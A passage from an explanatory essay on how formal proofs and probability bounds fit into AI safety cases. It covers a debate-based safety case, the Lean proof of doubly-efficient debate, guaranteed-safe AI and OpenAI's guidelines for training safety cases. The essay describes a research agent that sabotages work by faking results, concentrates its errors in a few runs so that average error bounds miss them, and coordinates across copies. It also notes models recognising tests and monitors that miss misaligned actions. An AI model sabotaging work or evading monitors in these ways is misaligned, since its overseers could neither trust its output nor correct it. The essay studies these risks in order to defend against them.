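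Engineers can calculate the toy filter's curvatures exactly, but for a larger model they might be only 90% sure of each premise. The probability that at least one of the three fails is then at most 10% + 10% + 10% = 30%, so the conclusion is at least 70% likely. If the premises are independent, all three hold with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. The conclusion could still be true if a premise fails, but the argument would no longer support it.

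The lemma itself can be wrong too. The table shows the effect of improving the lemma and of improving the premises.

| Premises | Lemma | Conclusion at least | If all are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 99% | 69% | 72.2% |
| 90%, 90%, 90% | certain | 70% | 72.9% |
| 95%, 90%, 90% | 99% | 74% | 76.2% |
| 99%, 99%, 99% | 99% | 96% | 96.1% |

Making the lemma certain adds one percentage point to the lower bound, while raising a single premise from 90% to 95% adds five. For a proof as short as the descent lemma's, a machine check probably adds less than one point.

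A machine check helps more when the proof is long and few people have read it. If a lemma is 80% likely to be right, the lower bound is 50%, and a machine check raises that bound to 70%. This is realistic, since ProofLoom's agents found 28 errors and gaps in the published sources for 33 algorithms.

A safety case can also offer several arguments for the same claim, and Buhl and colleagues suggest that a decent case might combine independent arguments even if each has flaws. If two independent arguments each have a 73% chance of working, there is a 93% chance that at least one works. But if the arguments share one premise, such as the premise about mail, and each has two others of its own, the chance falls to 87%, assuming each premise independently has a 90% chance of being true. Adding more arguments that rely on the shared premise can't raise the chance above 90%.

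All these percentages are judgements. Engineers can estimate rounding errors fairly objectively, but nobody can measure the probability that attackers will change their methods next month.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case in which theorems support some of the main claims. They imagine an AI agent, slightly more capable than people, that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then sends out something like a research paper. The company resets the datacentre before asking the next question.

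People would struggle to judge this work, so the company trains the agent through *debate*. One player, Alice, breaks an answer into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, assigns each a probability. They keep breaking down one disputed claim at a time, and a simulated human judge rules only on the last one. The rewards are supposed to make honesty the best strategy for both players.

| Claim | Proof needed | Other evidence | Main gap |
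|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has brought both players close to their best strategies (an approximate global equilibrium) | players with realistic computing power can reach such an equilibrium | rewards have stopped improving, and outputs look reasonable | no way yet to show that players aren't avoiding strategies that would earn more |
| 2. At any such equilibrium, at most a fraction ε′ of answers are wrong | debate gives nearly the same answers as a much longer process, M | theoretical arguments about M, trial debates, tests of the simulated judge | no evidence yet that M's answers survive small disturbances |
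| 3. In use, the error rate stays below ε | none | training continues on the agent's work in use | does not work where a single error could be disastrous |
| 4. An error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome | only a short probability calculation | experts' analysis of possible attacks | subtle sabotage spread over many runs |

Claim 2 depends most on a theorem. M is a debate in which the judge rules on every possible line of argument. If every claim splits into ten and the debate goes five levels deep, M needs 100,000 rulings, whereas a real debate follows one path and needs one. A proof would show that the two nearly agree, but not that M's answers are true. That depends on how well the judge rules and on whether step-by-step argument can settle the question. Good researchers know some things from experience that they couldn't defend step by step.

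The lemmas about gradient descent come closest to supporting claim 1, but in debate each player's objective changes as the other learns. Suppose Alice controls x and wants to make xy small, while Bob controls y and wants to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √1.01. After 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as when they started, even though each player's step would have improved its own score if the other had not moved. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain whether gradient descent can find the debate equilibrium in a realistic time.

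Claim 4 depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and successful sabotage takes ten bad actions. On average, a run contains one bad action. If errors are independent, ten or more occur in about one run in nine million. But an agent that wants to sabotage the work can concentrate its errors in a few runs. As many as one run in ten could then contain ten bad actions without changing the average. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across runs, but copies of the same model might choose the same run without communicating.

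Buhl and colleagues also give a formula for the total loss over T decisions, compared with what an aligned system would achieve. It is of the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost and k is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining. With k = 10, ε′ = 0.001 and a million decisions, this comes to 11,000ρ, ignoring a constant factor. If ρ is a few minutes of wasted work, the company can accept that. If one decision could release a dangerous program, the formula gives no comfort, which is why the sketch covers only *low-stakes* settings, where no small number of errors can do serious damage. Even for those settings, Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument with current techniques.

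### The Lean proof of doubly-efficient debate

Google DeepMind has released a machine-checked Lean proof for an older protocol, *doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023. The proof covers the version in which human judgements are random.

The protocol concerns a long computation that repeatedly uses people's answers to yes-or-no questions. Each question has a fixed probability of a yes, which Alice states as the computation proceeds. Bob can challenge any one of these probabilities, and the judge then asks people that question many times and compares the results with Alice's figure.

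The main hypothesis is that the computation is *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if the probability of each answer to its questions changes by at most δ, the probability of its final answer changes by at most Kδ. A computation that asks 100 questions and reports the answer to a randomly chosen one has K = 1. One that reports yes only if all 100 answers are yes has K = 100. If the probability of each yes falls from 1 to 0.99, the chance that this second computation reports yes falls from 100% to 37%.

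Under this hypothesis, and if the computation itself is reliable enough, an honest player with the correct answer wins more often than not, whatever the opponent does. The theorem also bounds the number of human judgements, which grows with K² but not with the length of the computation. It grows with K² because the judge has to detect errors of about 1/K in a probability, which takes about K² samples. For the computation with K = 100, the judge needs roughly 10,000 judgements, times a constant.

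The theorem shows that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that training finds it. It also assumes that the honest player can carry out the whole computation. In practice, Alice may present an argument whose flaw neither player can find. Buhl and colleagues based their sketch on a newer protocol designed to handle such arguments, so the Lean proof isn't the one their claim 2 needs. The newer protocol has a similar sensitivity condition, which they call stability. If a question fails it, the protocol gives no answer, which makes debate less useful but not less safe.

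### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Other researchers want a proof about the whole system and its effects. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues called this approach *guaranteed safe AI*. It requires a *world model* that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable general AI. Andrew Dickson (in 2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that nobody can model the world well enough for such proofs.

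The verifier is the least disputed part. Omohundro wants an untrusted AI to produce designs with proofs, and a small trusted program to check the proofs. Lean already checks AI-written mathematics this way.

A common objection is that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, let alone whether it is safe. Omohundro replies that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design systems whose safety can be proved. This is a good answer for a file gate or a cryptographic library, but a weaker one for a large neural network, because training sets the weights and nobody designs them to make a proof easy. But Omohundro also says his main aim is to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, which doesn't require a proof about how the attacking AI behaves.

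The dispute over the world model is harder to settle. Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro answers that physicists know the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on them. Both seem largely right. Even if the laws are known, nobody can use them to compute what a living cell or a crowd will do. Working models rely on measurements and problem-specific approximations, and engineers add safety margins for what the models leave out.

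A world model can support a proof without being exact, as long as it allows for everything that can happen. For weather, the lane-keeping proof needs only a limit of 0.35 m on how far a gust can push the car. A looser limit is easier to justify but proves less. There may be no useful limit on how people respond to a message. If the model allows every possible response, nobody can prove that any message is harmless.

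The specification raises a similar problem. A program can come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to state precisely that its ordinary-looking requests never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server, we would have to describe every server it might contact. Likewise, to state precisely that a new piece of DNA is harmless, we would have to describe the human body. Engineers can avoid the server problem by proving that the program contacts only servers on a fixed list, but that restriction also rules out much of what the program could usefully do.

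The critics are probably right that no one can currently guarantee an agent's effects on the whole world. Their objections are much weaker against proofs about components that engineers design and fully control. People still disagree about how much those components would protect us from an AI that can act outside them, for example by building its own hidden infrastructure. Omohundro accepts that this could be a huge problem.

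### ARIA's revised programme

The British research agency ARIA funds this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original hope, set out in a thesis from early 2024, was to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified *gatekeepers*. In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. AI has also progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for writing and checking formal proofs.

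Ammann says she wants to close the gap between how quickly AI agents write software and how quickly anyone can verify it. She wants verification to progress from "toy examples and isolated lemmas" to components, whole systems and software that people keep changing. The programme also aims to verify systems that combine software, physical machinery, chance and neural networks. A typical specification would limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

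Much of this depends on certificates, which TorchLean also uses. The standard example is a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is never negative and falls at every step until the system settles. If engineers find one for a power grid's controller, they don't have to follow every possible sequence of events. In gradient descent, the amount by which the loss exceeds its lower bound is a Lyapunov function whenever the descent lemma applies. In Ammann's plan, AI does the hard search for certificates, including ones represented by neural networks, and a small trusted program checks them.

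Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proofs get easier to produce, so part of the programme develops ways for people to examine these. The programme also covers run-time monitoring of the kind ModelPlex provides. It also addresses how a regulator who receives a proof can know that it is about the system the company actually runs, which the proof can't establish by itself.

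### Two criticisms from safety engineering

Bloomfield and Rushby think that most of the effort goes into *safe AI*, making the model itself trustworthy, when it should go into the *safe use of AI*, building a system that stays safe when the model fails. They consider aligning an opaque model intractable. In their view, engineers should first decide what the system is for, because the purpose determines which harms are possible and how much assurance each one needs. A mail filter and a medical adviser might use the same language model but need very different safety cases.

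By this standard, a lemma about training gets little weight, because it is about the part of the system Bloomfield and Rushby trust least. A lemma about a gate or monitor outside the model fits their approach much better, though these can't check everything a general-purpose agent does.

Feakins and colleagues argue that research on AI safety cases focuses too much on showing, after training, that a finished model doesn't misbehave. In other industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Engineers identify hazards, change the design to reduce them, and record why the remaining risk is acceptable. An aircraft engine is safe because of many decisions made during its development, and tests on the finished engine are only part of the evidence. A safety case written only to justify a decision already made can become what engineers call *paper safety*.

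The debate sketch partly answers this criticism, because its main evidence concerns how the company trains the agent. Lemmas about training could also help engineers make design choices, such as a penalty or a step size. But a safety case that relies on these lemmas has to change whenever the design does. For example, if engineers switch from plain gradient descent to AdamW, the old lemmas no longer apply, even if every test result stays the same.

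### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it expects that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

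The recommended technical measures cover three areas:

- Alignment training: people and AI agents review the training data, graders penalise models that exploit flaws in a task, and developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
- Containment: developers use models from the training run to attack the sandbox and the systems around it, then close the gaps they find. They also store records of what agents did where no one can alter them.
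- Monitoring: a live system looks for misaligned actions and alerts a person on call. If nobody responds in time, the training run pauses automatically.

卜 describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately.

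In their accounts of the guidelines, The Indian Express and 卜 list evidence from reviews, attacks on the system, monitoring and investigations, but neither mentions formal proof.

OpenAI's later announcements have a similar emphasis. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company reports that it has introduced safety cases and trains frontier models without live internet access. It relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails the others can limit the harm. It has also brought in four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims:

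- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

None of these claims follows from descent or contraction. The descent lemma applies in the same way whether the loss rewards honest work or successful cheating, so it doesn't support the claim about rewards, though the two may sound similar. At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Meeting that threshold would also mainly require measurement.

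Proofs could still support some parts of such a safety case. The automatic pause is a good candidate because its rule is simple and exact: the run stops if an alert goes unanswered for a set number of minutes. Engineers could prove that a small program follows this rule for every possible sequence of alerts and replies. But if the monitor detects only 95% of misaligned actions, the program never receives an alert for the other 5%.

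### Uses that do not depend on the whole argument

A lemma can help engineers narrow the search for the cause of a failure, even when the safety case as a whole is uncertain. Suppose engineers believe that L is 10, they choose a step size of 0.1, and the loss rises. The descent lemma rules this out for exact gradient steps on a loss with L = 10. If a computer has checked the lemma, the engineers don't need to look for a mistake in the mathematics. Either the curvature is higher than they thought, or the program did not take the step they intended, perhaps because of rounding or a sampled gradient, or the measurement of the loss is wrong.

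Formalising a lemma also produces a list of premises that a safety case can adopt. Lean rejects a proof that uses an unstated assumption, so whoever writes the safety case can turn each hypothesis or added axiom into a claim and assign someone to find evidence for it. Sometimes formalising also shortens the list. For example, Optlib's convergence theorem for convex losses holds for any comparison point, so nobody who uses it has to show that a minimum exists.

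The list also tells engineers what to monitor. For the mail filter, the three premises lead to three checks.

| Premise | What to monitor | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | the largest curvature whenever the training data change | a value above 3, when a step size of 0.5 requires it to stay below 4 |
| Rounding | occasional training steps, repeated with more precise arithmetic | a difference of more than 0.000001 |
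| Mail | whether the two features agree in each incoming email | any email in which they disagree, since none did in training |

Suppose each of the three premises has a 10% chance of failing, and monitoring catches 80% of failures in time for the company to stop using the filter. Each premise then has a 2% chance of failing without being caught in time, so the chance that this happens to any of them is at most 6%. The company can therefore claim, with at least 94% probability, that either all the premises hold or it has stopped using the filter in time. Without monitoring, it could claim only that all the premises hold with at least 70% probability.

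But a warning can come too late, as it can with the car's monitor. The first email in which the features disagree may be the attack, so the program should not deliver it until a person has checked it.
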